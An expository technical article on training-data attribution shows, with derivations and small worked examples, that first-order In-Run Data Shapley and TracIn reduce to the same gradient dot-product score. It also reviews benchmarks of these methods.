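# First-order In-Run Data Shapley and TracIn: the same gradient score under two names

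## Training-data attribution, gradient steps and the Shapley value

Training-data attribution methods score each training example for its effect on a model's behaviour. Two such methods are TracIn, which a team at Google published in 2020, and first-order In-Run Data Shapley, which researchers at Princeton, Berkeley and Virginia Tech introduced in 2024. Both estimate how much each training example lowered the model's loss on a given test example. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's prediction is.

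Training-data attribution is used for purposes such as finding wrong labels, cleaning datasets and paying the people who supplied the data. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), a survey of the field, describes the aim as apportioning credit and blame for a model's behaviour among its training examples. An example has positive influence if it improves the prediction and negative influence if it worsens it. The survey sorts the main methods into two families. Retraining-based methods repeatedly train the model on different subsets of the data and compare the results. Gradient-based methods, including TracIn, estimate influence from how well the gradients of training and test examples line up. In-Run Data Shapley takes its definition from a retraining-based method but is computed from gradients.

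### Loss, gradients and one training step

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which we write as a single vector $w$. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that appears often in this literature, has 124 million parameters. The loss $\ell(w, z)$ measures how badly the model with parameters $w$ does on example $z$. For a language model, the loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the actual next word.

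The gradient $\nabla \ell(w, z)$ is a vector whose entries give the rate at which the loss on $z$ changes as each parameter increases. Moving the parameters a short distance against the gradient therefore lowers the loss on $z$.

Stochastic gradient descent trains the model by repeating this move. At step $t$ the algorithm draws a small group of training examples, the batch $B_t$, and updates the parameters:

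$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla \ell(w_t, z)$$

The learning rate $\eta_t$ is a small positive number that scales the step. In practice the update usually averages the gradients of the batch instead of summing them. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) includes the division by the batch size in $\eta_t$, as does the formula above. A run of $T$ steps produces the parameter vectors $w_0, w_1, \dots, w_T$.

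A test example $z'$ plays no part in the update, but its loss moves anyway, because the parameters have moved. Calculus offers a cheap estimate of how far. Write $\Delta_t = w_{t+1} - w_t$ for the change in the parameters at step $t$. The first-order Taylor approximation treats the loss as a straight line over that short distance:

$$\ell(w_{t+1}, z') \approx \ell(w_t, z') + \Delta_t \cdot \nabla \ell(w_t, z')$$

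The dot stands for the inner product: multiply matching entries of the two vectors and add up the results. Filling in $\Delta_t$ from the update rule and rearranging gives the loss reduction, meaning loss before minus loss after, so that a positive number is an improvement:

$$\ell(w_t, z') - \ell(w_{t+1}, z') \approx \eta_t \sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla \ell(w_t, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(w_t, z)$$

Each term in the sum contains the dot product of the test example's gradient and one training example's gradient, both taken at the same parameters. If the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, the dot product is positive, and a small gradient step that lowers the training example's loss also lowers the test example's loss. If they point in roughly opposite directions, the step raises the test example's loss.

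The error in the Taylor estimate is easy to calculate for a model with a single parameter $w$. Let the loss on an example with target $y$ be $\frac{1}{2}(w - y)^2$, whose gradient is $w - y$. Start at $w = 0$, with one training example and one test example that both have target 1. Both gradients are $-1$ and the test loss is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimated loss reduction is $0.1 \times (-1) \times (-1) = 0.1$. The actual step takes $w$ to 0.1 and the test loss to 0.405, a reduction of 0.095. With a learning rate of 0.01, the estimate is 0.01 and the true reduction is 0.00995. The error is a hundred times smaller because the term that the approximation drops grows with the square of the learning rate. If the training example is mislabeled as $-1$, its gradient becomes $+1$, the dot product becomes $-1$, and the step raises the test loss.

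The first-order estimate is reasonably accurate on real networks. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced TracIn in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. For 100 test images on a network that recognizes handwritten digits, they found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual loss change at each step. On GPT-2, Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation above 0.94 between the true one-step loss change and its first-order estimate.

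### Utility functions and the Shapley value

The other line of thought comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide what a group of players earns together. Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for this in the early 1950s. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described a player's value as "his expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

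To make that exact one needs a utility function $U$, a rule that gives every subset $S$ of the players a number, the payoff which that subset would earn by itself. The empty set earns zero. The marginal contribution of player $z$ to a subset $S$ is $U(S \cup \{z\}) - U(S)$, the amount by which the payoff changes when $z$ joins. Imagine the players joining one at a time. The Shapley value of $z$ is its marginal contribution at the moment it joins, averaged over all $N!$ orders in which $N$ players could arrive. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, give this form together with an equivalent one that runs over subsets:

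$$\phi_z(U) = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{z\}} \frac{1}{N \binom{N-1}{|S|}} \left[ U(S \cup \{z\}) - U(S) \right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of all $N$ players. The weight in front of the bracket is the probability that exactly the players in $S$ come before $z$ in a uniformly random ordering, because $z$ is equally likely to be in any of the $N$ positions and, given its position, every subset of the right size is equally likely to precede it.

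Two hospitals, $a$ and $b$, pool their records to train a diagnostic model. The model gains 6 points of accuracy over guessing when trained on $a$'s records alone, 4 on $b$'s alone, and 8 on both, since the records partly overlap. If $a$ joins first, it contributes 6 and $b$ adds 2. If $b$ joins first, it contributes 4 and $a$ adds 4. Averaging over the two orders gives $a$ a value of 5 and $b$ a value of 3.

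Leave-one-out, a simpler rule, scores each player only by how much the full group's value falls when that player withdraws. It gives $a$ a score of $8 - 4 = 4$ and $b$ a score of $8 - 6 = 2$, which leaves two of the eight points unassigned.

The case for Shapley's rule over the alternatives rests on four axioms, conditions that a fair division might reasonably have to meet:

- Null player: if adding $z$ never changes the payoff of any subset, then $\phi_z(U) = 0$.
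- Symmetry: if $U(S \cup \{z_i\}) = U(S \cup \{z_j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither player, then $\phi_{z_i}(U) = \phi_{z_j}(U)$.
- Linearity: if a utility is a weighted sum of two others, $U = \alpha V + \beta W$, then $\phi_z(U) = \alpha \, \phi_z(V) + \beta \, \phi_z(W)$.
- Efficiency: the values add up to the payoff of the whole group, $\sum_{z \in D} \phi_z(U) = U(D)$.

Shapley proved that the average above is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. The hospital example shows why. The hospitals' utility equals 6 times a game worth 1 whenever $a$ is present, plus 4 times a game worth 1 whenever $b$ is present, minus 2 times a game worth 1 only when both are present. In the first game, $b$ is a null player and gets 0, so by efficiency $a$ gets 1. Likewise, $b$ gets 1 and $a$ gets 0 in the second. In the third, symmetry and efficiency give each player $\tfrac12$. By linearity,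 $a$ gets $6 - 2 \cdot \tfrac12 = 5$ and $b$ gets $4 - 2 \cdot \tfrac12 = 3$. Every utility function can be broken up into simple games like these, so the axioms determine every player's value.

The other three conditions don't single out the Shapley value without efficiency, the requirement that the shares add up to the total. Leave-one-out also meets those three, but its scores for the two hospitals, 4 and 2, are not a multiple of the Shapley values, 5 and 3. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, the paper that brought the phrase Data Shapley into machine learning, list only those three conditions and wrongly conclude that they fix the formula up to a constant factor.

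### Data Shapley by retraining

To apply the Shapley value to training data, Ghorbani and Zou treat the training examples as the players. The payoff of a subset $S$ is the held-out performance of a model trained from scratch on $S$ alone. An example's value therefore depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the data. Ghorbani and Zou consider this desirable, since an example that is valuable to a logistic regression may have little value for a neural network. Jia and colleagues proposed the same set-up in the same year, motivated by a hospital's patient records.

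On small problems, low scores can identify harmful training data. Ghorbani and Zou planted wrong labels in three datasets and inspected examples in order from the lowest score. They found the wrong labels sooner than with leave-one-out, which did little better than random inspection on two of the three models. Removing the patients with the lowest scores from a disease-prediction dataset improved the model.

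Computing the Shapley value exactly requires one trained model for every subset of the training data. For a thousand training examples that is $2^{1000}$ models, a number with 302 digits. The usual alternative is to sample random orders of the examples. For each order, one adds the examples one by one, retrains after each addition and records the change in performance, then averages the changes over many orders. Ghorbani and Zou also stop partway through an order once further examples barely change the result. Jia and colleagues calculate that, for a fixed accuracy, the number of orders must grow like $N \log N$. Each order takes $N$ trainings, so the total grows like $N^2 \log N$. For a million examples that is more than ten trillion training runs, before constant factors. Their improved algorithm needs on the order of $N (\log N)^2$ runs, which is still close to two hundred million. Developers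 of large language models can train a model only once or a few times, so better sampling alone can't make retraining practical for them.

Randomness in training is another difficulty, besides the amount of computation. The starting parameters and batch order can differ between runs, and Wang and colleagues point out that the scores can vary considerably from one calculation to the next on the same data. It is also unclear whether to retune the learning rate and batch size for each subset, which can change the values a good deal. The axioms don't settle these questions, because they constrain how to divide a payoff but not which payoff to use. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *The Surprising Amount of Arbitrariness in Shapley-Value Data Valuation*, argue that the number of decisions practitioners must make threatens the method's promised fairness.

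### Three questions about one example

A score for a training example can answer at least three different questions, and much confusion in this field comes from mixing them up.

One can ask for the example's share of the loss reduction in this particular run. This means dividing the total drop in test loss among the examples that the algorithm used, without considering a different run.

A different measure, the removal effect, is how much the final test loss would differ if training were repeated without the example. Influence functions, a family of methods older than TracIn, try to estimate this counterfactual difference without retraining.

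Retraining-based Data Shapley measures a training example's average effect over retrainings on many subsets of the data. It describes the learning algorithm in general, not a particular model.

The answers can differ even in the earlier one-parameter model. Suppose the training set has two identical examples, $a$ and $b$, both with target 1, and the test example also has target 1. Training starts at $w = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.5 and makes one pass, first over $a$, then over $b$. The step on $a$ lowers the test loss from 0.5 to 0.125, and the step on $b$ lowers it to 0.031. If either example were missing, the run would end at 0.125.

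| Example | Share of the loss reduction in this run | Removal effect | Average over retrainings (Shapley) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, used first | 0.375 | 0.094 | 0.234 |
| $b$, used second | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.234 |
| Sum | 0.469 | 0.188 | 0.469 |

Both $a$'s large share and its small removal effect are correct. Its step produced most of the improvement in the actual run, but the model would have done nearly as well without $a$ because $b$ would have produced much the same improvement. Garima and colleagues use the case of copies to argue against removal as a measure of influence: deleting one copy is likely to change nothing, although the copies together matter a great deal. This is a good objection if the aim is to explain where a model's performance came from, but someone deciding whether to delete a record still needs the removal effect.

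The order of the data also matters, and it gave $a$ and $b$ different shares in the run even though they are identical examples. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) note in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that influence functions assume a learning algorithm unaffected by data order, but modern training is sensitive to it.

The In-Run paper by Wang and colleagues recommends judging the general quality of data with a measure that does not depend on the randomness of one run, and explaining a deployed model's behaviour with a score tied to that model. TracIn and In-Run Data Shapley are both scores of the second kind, and both aim to divide up the loss reduction of a single run.

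They go about it in very different ways. TracIn adds up the Taylor estimates of the loss reduction over the steps that used an example. In-Run Data Shapley treats every step as a small cooperative game among the examples in the batch, works out their Shapley values, and adds those up over the run. Write $g_t(z)$ for the gradient of the loss on $z$ at the parameters $w_t$. In the first-order version of In-Run Data Shapley, which puts the Taylor estimate in place of the exact payoff, the score of training example $z$ for test example $z'$ is

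$$\sum_{t \,:\, z \in B_t} \eta_t \, g_t(z') \cdot g_t(z)$$

and this is also the formula for TracIn, with the same convention for the learning rate. Wang and colleagues point out the match themselves and offer it as a new way to understand the older method. It is an odd coincidence on its face. The Shapley value is an average over every order in which the players could join, and the derivation of TracIn contains no players, no orders and no axioms, only a straight-line estimate of how far the loss moved.

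## TracIn and its three versions

A model's loss on a test example changes only when its parameters change, and the parameters change only at training steps, so the total change in test loss is the sum of the changes at each step. If a step used a single training example, the whole change at that step can be credited to that example as its score. Garima and colleagues built TracIn on this observation. They liken it to the fundamental theorem of calculus, by which the difference between a function's values at two points is the sum of its small changes along the path between them.

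The score has three versions. TracInIdeal uses exact loss changes. TracIn replaces these with gradient dot products, which also lets it handle batches. TracInCP computes the dot products only at a few saved copies of the model, and Garima and colleagues, who defined all three versions, used it for most of their experiments.

### Exact loss changes: TracInIdeal

Suppose that step $t$ of training uses one example, $z_t$. The TracInIdeal score of a training example $z$ for a test example $z'$ adds up the loss reductions at the steps that used $z$:

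$$\text{TracInIdeal}(z, z') = \sum_{t \,:\, z_t = z} \left[ \ell(w_t, z') - \ell(w_{t+1}, z') \right]$$

Garima and colleagues call a training example a proponent of the prediction if its score is positive and an opponent if its score is negative. The "test" example can be any example whose prediction one wants to explain, including a training example.

Their Lemma 3.1 states that the scores of all $n$ training examples add up to the total loss reduction. The proof takes two lines. Every step used exactly one example, so each step's loss reduction appears in exactly one example's score, and adding the scores adds up the reductions of all $T$ steps:

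$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{TracInIdeal}(z_i, z') = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[ \ell(w_t, z') - \ell(w_{t+1}, z') \right] = \ell(w_0, z') - \ell(w_T, z')$$

In the middle expression, the loss at $w_1$ and at every later step except the last appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so these losses cancel and only the first and last terms remain. The result has the same form as Shapley's efficiency axiom, but the proof uses no game theory.

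The lemma is also weaker than it looks, because it would still hold if each step's entire loss reduction were assigned to whichever example comes first alphabetically. The reason to assign it to $z_t$ is a separate, causal one. Under plain gradient descent on one example at a time, $z_t$ alone determines the step. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that this requires training without momentum, a common technique that carries part of earlier updates into the current one.

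The two identical examples $a$ and $b$ from the one-parameter model have TracInIdeal scores of 0.375 and 0.094, which are their shares of the loss reduction in that run. Calculating these scores for a real network requires the loss on $z'$ before and after every step, so one must either choose the test examples before training or save the parameters from every step. Garima and colleagues considered this impractical.

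### Gradients and batches: TracIn

When each step uses one example, the first-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss reduction at that step as $\eta_t \, g_t(z') \cdot g_t(z)$, where $g_t(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$ at the parameters $w_t$. Adding these terms over the steps that used $z$ gives TracIn. The scores now add up to the total loss reduction only approximately. For $a$ and $b$, the TracIn scores are 0.5 and 0.125, which add up to 0.625, while the true loss reduction was 0.469. The gap is wide because that example uses a very large learning rate of 0.5.

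In practice, each training step averages the gradients of a batch of $b$ examples, so the $b$ examples jointly cause one loss change. Garima and colleagues decided that they could not extend TracInIdeal to this case because there is "no obvious way to redistribute the loss change" among the examples.

The simplest option is to split the change in test loss equally among the examples in the batch, but Hammoudeh and Lowd explain why this fails. For example, the one-parameter model at $w = 0$ with a test target of 1 might train on a batch of two examples, one with target 1 and one mislabeled as $-1$. Their gradients are $-1$ and $+1$, which average to zero, so neither the parameter nor the test loss changes. Equal shares give both examples a score of zero, although the first pushed the parameter in the right direction and the second pushed it back. Testing each example alone doesn't solve the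 problem either, because the loss is curved and each example's effect depends on the rest of the batch.

The first-order approximation avoids the difficulty, because its estimate of the loss reduction is a sum with one term for each training example in the batch. Garima and colleagues assign each example its own term and add up over the steps whose batch contained it:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{t \,:\, z \in B_t} \frac{\eta_t}{b} \, g_t(z') \cdot g_t(z)$$

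With a learning rate of 0.5, the correctly labeled example in the small batch scores $+0.25$ and the mislabeled one scores $-0.25$. The two scores sum to zero, as they should. The factor $1/b$ comes from averaging the gradients, and the formula for first-order In-Run Shapley includes it in the learning rate.

Garima and colleagues give no argument for this division beyond the form of the sum. They did not apply the Shapley value to the batch, though their related-work section cites both of the 2019 papers that applied it to training data, by Ghorbani and Zou and by Jia and colleagues, as ways to score an example's influence on a model's overall accuracy.

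### Saved checkpoints: TracInCP

TracIn still needs the parameters and the batch from every step. One network in the original experiments trained for 270 passes over 50,000 images in batches of 1,000, which makes 13,500 steps. Developers usually save the parameters only now and then, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. TracInCP uses $k$ of these, taken at steps $t_1, \dots, t_k$:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, g_{t_i}(z') \cdot g_{t_i}(z)$$

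The derivation assumes that training visits each example exactly once between consecutive checkpoints and that the learning rate stays at $\eta_i$ throughout that interval. Each example then contributes one term per interval. The parameters at the moment of the visit are unknown, so the formula uses those of the next checkpoint, which adds an error. Garima and colleagues say that the once-per-interval assumption matters only for an approximate version of Lemma 3.1, and that the score is useful without it. They also leave out the factor $1/b$. This does not affect the ranking of the examples when the batch size is fixed, but the sum of the scores is comparable to a loss reduction only with the factor restored.

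TracIn counts an example only at the steps that used it, whereas TracInCP scores every example at every checkpoint. Identical examples therefore always get identical TracInCP scores. With TracIn their scores can differ by several orders of magnitude, according to Hammoudeh and Lowd, because the copies usually land in different batches. The scores of $a$ and $b$ show the contrast on a small scale:

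| Version | $a$, used first | $b$, used second | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracInIdeal | 0.375 | 0.094 | 0.469 |
| TracIn | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| TracInCP, one checkpoint at the end | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.063 |

The TracInCP scores are small because the gradients have shrunk to a quarter of their original size by the end of training. Garima and colleagues regard the equal scores as, in a sense, an improvement on the ideal version, since the data would come in a different order in another run. Whether they are an improvement depends on the question, because the order matters to someone who wants to know what happened in this run.

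*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* also offers a second interpretation of the TracInCP formula, as the influence a training example would have had if training had visited it at each checkpoint. Under this interpretation, TracInCP can score an example that was never in the training set, which TracIn would score as zero. But TracInCP then estimates the effect of hypothetical extra steps instead of dividing up a loss reduction that took place.

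With a single checkpoint, the learning rate multiplies every score by the same constant and can be dropped. What remains is the plain gradient dot product at one set of parameters $w$:

$$\nabla \ell(w, z) \cdot \nabla \ell(w, z')$$

The single-checkpoint score estimates, up to scale, how much one further small step on $z$ would lower the loss on $z'$. Researchers often call it GradDot and compute it from the finished model. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, attribute this practice to the substantial overhead of using several checkpoints. The score is sometimes called TracInCP too, as in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025), which uses that label for scores from the final checkpoint alone.

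Garima and colleagues advised against relying on the final model, because gradients are tiny once training has converged and the scores can be noisy. On their handwritten-digit network, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training correlated better with the full TracIn scores than scores from the last checkpoint did. They recommended choosing checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, with more of them where it falls fastest.

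Even with a few checkpoints, TracIn takes a lot of memory and computation for a large network, because each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. Garima and colleagues therefore compress the gradients with a random matrix $G$ that has far fewer rows than columns. They scale its entries so that $G^\top G$ equals the identity matrix on average, so $(Gu) \cdot (Gv)$ equals $u \cdot v$ on average for any two vectors $u$ and $v$. Using more rows reduces the noise in this estimate. For a network trained on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet, they used three checkpoints and only the final layer, and compressed each gradient to 1,472 numbers. One can store the compressed gradients once and search them for the closest matches to each new test example.

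### The original experiments

The main test of TracIn was finding wrong labels. Garima and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and then changed the labels of 10% of the training images. They replaced each label with the incorrect class that the classifier had rated most likely, so the errors were plausible. Retraining on the corrupted data lowered test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%.

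They then ranked the training images by self-influence, the score an example receives when it is also the test example. The first 20% of the images in the TracInCP ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with 20% for a random order. For influence functions and representer points, a method that explains predictions from the network's last layer, the figure was less than 50%. Correcting the labels found with TracInCP also improved test accuracy more than correcting those found with the other two methods. All three methods used only the last layer, so TracInCP's lead did not come from using more layers.

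The result is less informative about how well TracIn explains predictions. When $z$ and $z'$ are the same example, the gradient dot product is the squared length of one gradient, so ranking by self-influence amounts to ranking by gradient size over training. The experiment shows that mislabeled images keep unusually large gradients, but it doesn't compare the gradients of different examples, as TracIn does to explain a prediction.

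Garima and colleagues could calculate TracIn at every step and on all 240,000 parameters of a smaller network, trained on the MNIST set of handwritten digits. Ranking by full TracIn found wrong labels slightly sooner than ranking by TracInCP. The correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual one-step loss changes also comes from this network. Each data point is one update step and one test image, and the prediction is the sum of the terms for the whole batch. The correlation is therefore good evidence for the batch total but no evidence for how that total is divided among the members, because moving credit from one member to another would not change the sum.

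Pruthi et al. also applied TracIn to a model that classifies Wikipedia articles by subject. For the article on Manuel Azaña, a president of Spain, the strongest opponents of the correct label were articles labeled "artist", including one on a pop singer who is also a politician. This suggests that the model had learned to link the two occupations from its training data. The pattern was clear only after they removed the training examples that the model misclassified. Those examples have a high loss and hence large gradients, so they appeared as strong proponents or opponents of many unrelated predictions.

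### TracIn in later benchmarks

In their survey, Hammoudeh and Lowd list several advantages of TracIn over older gradient methods. It requires no second derivatives, does not assume that training has converged, works on partly trained models, and can show when during training an example mattered. Other researchers adapted it to generative models and to ensembles of decision trees. The weakness Hammoudeh and Lowd stress is that TracIn assumes plain gradient descent, while most large models are trained with other optimizers.

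Since 2023, researchers have mostly judged TracIn by the linear datamodeling score, which *TRAK* (2023) brought to the field along with a rival attribution method of the same name. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time, and retrain the model on each subset several times to average out the randomness of training. The attribution method predicts the result for each subset, usually by summing the scores of its examples. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual results across the subsets, averaged over many test examples.

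This measure tests how well a method predicts the outcome of retraining, which TracIn was not defined to do. Even exact TracInIdeal scores can fail such a test. The scores of $a$ and $b$ differ by a factor of four, although leaving out either one raises the final loss by the same amount. *Integrated Influence* (2025) makes a related objection, that gradient similarity may not be a good proxy for influence. This objection is sound if influence means the effect of removing an example, but if it means the effect of a small step, the gradient dot product gives that effect to first order.

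TracIn was a baseline in the original TRAK comparison, where TRAK offered a much better balance of accuracy and computation. TracInCP was still among the four methods that Vary and colleagues used in November 2026 to test ways of estimating the linear datamodeling score with less computation. They averaged its scores over 20 separately trained copies of BERT, with five checkpoints each, and 10 copies of GPT-2, with six checkpoints each. Averaging reduces the noise, but the averaged scores describe typical training rather than any particular run.

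Stronger tools now exist for estimating the effect of removing training examples. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library for data attribution and tests it on GPT-2 with 400 retrained models. MAGIC, which differentiates the final loss through the entire training run, reached a linear datamodeling score of 0.98. SOURCE, which approximates the same calculation, reached 0.39, and EK-FAC, a version of influence functions, reached 0.26. The comparison did not include TracIn, though the library offers TracIn's random projection for compressing gradients.

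Other benchmarks measure whether a method can find particular training examples. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested the single-checkpoint dot product and a variant that uses cosine similarity, which divides out the lengths of the two gradients. One task was to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations, and another was to find the training texts that support a given fact. The table below gives the results for Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The last column is a baseline that compares the model's internal representations of two texts and uses no gradients. A perfect ranking would score 1 on the two safety tasks.

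| Task | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe examples among ordinary conversations | 0.371 | 0.567 | 0.989 |
| The same, with safe look-alikes added | 0.234 | 0.442 | 0.585 |
| Supporting texts for a fact, share found in the top 50 | 0.226 | 0.626 | 0.625 |

No method was best on every task, but cosine similarity beat the dot product on all of these measures for all three models that Jiao and colleagues tried. The usual explanation, given by Isonuma and Titov, is that a few outlying training examples have very large gradients, which inflate their scores whatever the test example is. LESS, a descendant of TracIn for choosing fine-tuning data, also uses cosine similarity. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains that LESS does this because long answers would otherwise dominate the selection.

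Isonuma and Titov also compared TracIn with retraining directly. They fine-tuned a language model on each of two mixtures of four small synthetic datasets, then left out each dataset in turn to measure its true influence on a test task. In both mixtures, TracIn correctly ranked the two datasets that taught the test task above the two unrelated ones, but it put the two relevant datasets in the wrong order. Cosine similarity on the finished model ranked all four correctly in both mixtures.

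In October 2026, Yu, Wang and colleagues (*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*) published a benchmark built on invented facts. They taught a language model, for example, that a made-up function always returns a certain value, then checked whether each method ranked the documents that taught this fact above all other documents. TracIn never recovered more than 35% of the right documents, while a simple keyword search did well throughout.

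Yu and colleagues trace part of the failure to the loss function. Language models usually train on the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct next word. Its gradient contains the factor $1 - p$, so it is close to zero for words that the model predicts with confidence, including those that state a well-learned fact. Averaging over a whole document then weakens the remaining signal. In one test, the plain gradient dot product recovered 1% of the right documents. When they removed the factor $1 - p$ and counted only the ten highest-scoring words of each document, it recovered all of them.

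These repairs make the scores unsuitable for dividing a loss reduction among training examples. Training moved the parameters along the full cross-entropy gradient, so scores that rescale the gradient or drop most words' contributions to it no longer estimate how much each example's updates lowered the loss, and their sum no longer approximates the total reduction. The examples with very large gradients that spoil a search for relevant documents also moved the parameters furthest.

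## Why the first-order Shapley value of a training step is a gradient dot product

Garima and colleagues saw no obvious way to divide a batch's joint loss change among its members. The Shapley value is designed to divide a group's joint payoff, so Wang and colleagues treat each training step as a small cooperative game. This requires no retraining, because one can calculate what a single step would have done with only part of the batch.

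### The one-step game

The players in the one-step game at step $t$ are the examples in the batch $B_t$. To find the payoff of a subset $S$, start from the parameters $w_t$ that the actual run had reached, update them with the gradients of the examples in $S$ only, and measure how far the loss on the test example $z'$ falls:

$$U_t(S) = \ell(w_t, z') - \ell\Big(w_t - \eta_t \sum_{z \in S} g_t(z),\; z'\Big)$$

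The empty set does not move the parameters, so its value is zero. The value of the full batch is the loss reduction the run achieved at that step. Every other subset corresponds to a step the run could have taken but didn't.

In retraining-based Data Shapley, a subset's payoff can change from one training run to the next. The one-step game gives each subset a single payoff because it keeps the batch the run drew and any other random choices made at that step, such as which parts of the network were switched off by dropout.

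The game for the whole run adds up the one-step games. Its players are all $N$ training examples, and a subset $S$ earns

$$U(S) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} U_t(S \cap B_t)$$

where $S \cap B_t$ is the part of $S$ that was in the batch at step $t$. In-Run Data Shapley is the Shapley value of this game. Wang and colleagues interpret $U(S)$ as the loss change over the whole run if training had used only $S$, although each one-step game starts from parameters that the complete data produced.

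By the linearity axiom, the Shapley value of a sum of games is the sum of their Shapley values, so $\phi_z(U) = \sum_t \phi_z(U_t)$. An example outside the batch is a null player at that step, so its value there is zero. It also doesn't change the values of the batch members, because a random order of all $N$ examples puts the batch members in a random order, and the marginal contribution of $z$ depends only on the batch members that come before it. We can therefore compute each step's Shapley values from its batch alone and sum them over steps.

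By efficiency, the scores at each step add up to the loss reduction at that step, so the scores for the whole run add up to $\ell(w_0, z') - \ell(w_T, z')$. In-Run Data Shapley has this property for batches of any size, while TracInIdeal has it only for training with one example per step. By linearity, an example's score for a whole test set is the sum of its scores for the individual test examples.

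Solving even one of these games exactly takes a lot of computation. A batch of 16 examples has 65,536 subsets, and each requires a separate test loss calculation. Wang and colleagues avoid this by replacing the payoff with its Taylor approximation.

### From the game to the dot product

The first-order Taylor estimate works for a step on any subset $S$ just as it does for a step on the full batch. The approximate payoff is therefore a sum with one term for each example in $S$:

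$$U_t^{(1)}(S) = \sum_{z \in S} c_t(z), \qquad \text{where } c_t(z) = \eta_t \, g_t(z') \cdot g_t(z)$$

This utility is additive because each example $z$ in $S$ contributes an amount $c_t(z)$ that depends on $z$, the test example and the current parameters, but not on the rest of $S$.

The marginal contribution of $z$ to any subset $S$ of the other batch members follows at once, because all the other terms cancel:

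$$U_t^{(1)}(S \cup \{z\}) - U_t^{(1)}(S) = c_t(z)$$

The Shapley value averages this quantity over subsets. With $b$ examples in the batch,

$$\phi_z(U_t^{(1)}) = \sum_{S \subseteq B_t \setminus \{z\}} \frac{1}{b \binom{b-1}{|S|}} \, c_t(z) = c_t(z)$$

The second equality holds because the weights are probabilities that add up to 1, and an average of equal numbers is that number.

Adding up over the steps gives the result that Wang and colleagues state as Theorem 3:

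$$\phi_z(U^{(1)}) = \sum_{t \,:\, z \in B_t} \eta_t \, g_t(z') \cdot g_t(z)$$

The proof relies on the update being a sum with one term per example, as in plain gradient descent. The update in Adam, the optimizer used to train most large language models, is not such a sum, and *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) proposes a separate formula for Adam.

### One step of linear regression

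A model with two parameters predicts $w \cdot x$ for an input $x$, and its loss on an example with target $y$ is $\frac{1}{2}(w \cdot x - y)^2$. The gradient is $(w \cdot x - y)\,x$, the prediction error times the input. Training starts at $w = (0, 0)$ with a learning rate of 0.1. The batch contains two examples, and the update sums their gradients.

| Example | Input $x$ | Target $y$ | Gradient | Dot product with test gradient | Score |
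|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | (−1, 0) | 2 | 0.2 |
| Training example 2 | (1, 1) | 2 | (−2, −2) | 4 | 0.4 |
| Test example | (1, 0) | 2 | (−2, 0) | | |

In the first-order game, example 1 alone has value 0.2, example 2 alone has value 0.4, and the pair has value 0.6. Example 1 adds 0.2 and example 2 adds 0.4 whichever joins first, so averaging over the two orders leaves these contributions unchanged.

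Example 2 gets the higher score because its prediction error is twice as large. Its second input feature doesn't affect the score, since the test example has a zero there. The actual step moves the parameters to (0.3, 0.2) and lowers the test loss from 2 to 1.445, a reduction of 0.555. The first-order approximation gives 0.6 because it ignores the curvature of the loss.

### Sign, batch size and names

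The formula in Theorem 3 is the TracIn formula for batches, apart from two conventions and a confusion over names.

Wang and colleagues define the payoff as the loss after the step minus the loss before it, the reverse of the definition above. Their Theorem 3 therefore has a minus sign in front, and a helpful example gets a negative score. The rest of their paper treats positive scores as helpful. They remove training texts with negative scores as harmful, and they describe the scores as adding up to the loss reduction. By linearity, reversing the sign of the payoff reverses the sign of every Shapley value, so the slip has no deeper consequences.

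TracIn has a factor $1/b$, where $b$ is the batch size, that Wang and colleagues include in the learning rate. If the regression update averages the two gradients and uses a learning rate of 0.2, the step is the same as before, and so are the TracIn scores, $\frac{0.2}{2} \times 2 = 0.2$ and $\frac{0.2}{2} \times 4 = 0.4$. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) equates the first-order score with TracIn at a batch size of 1, where $1/b = 1$, but the formulas match at every batch size if both treat the learning rate in the same way.

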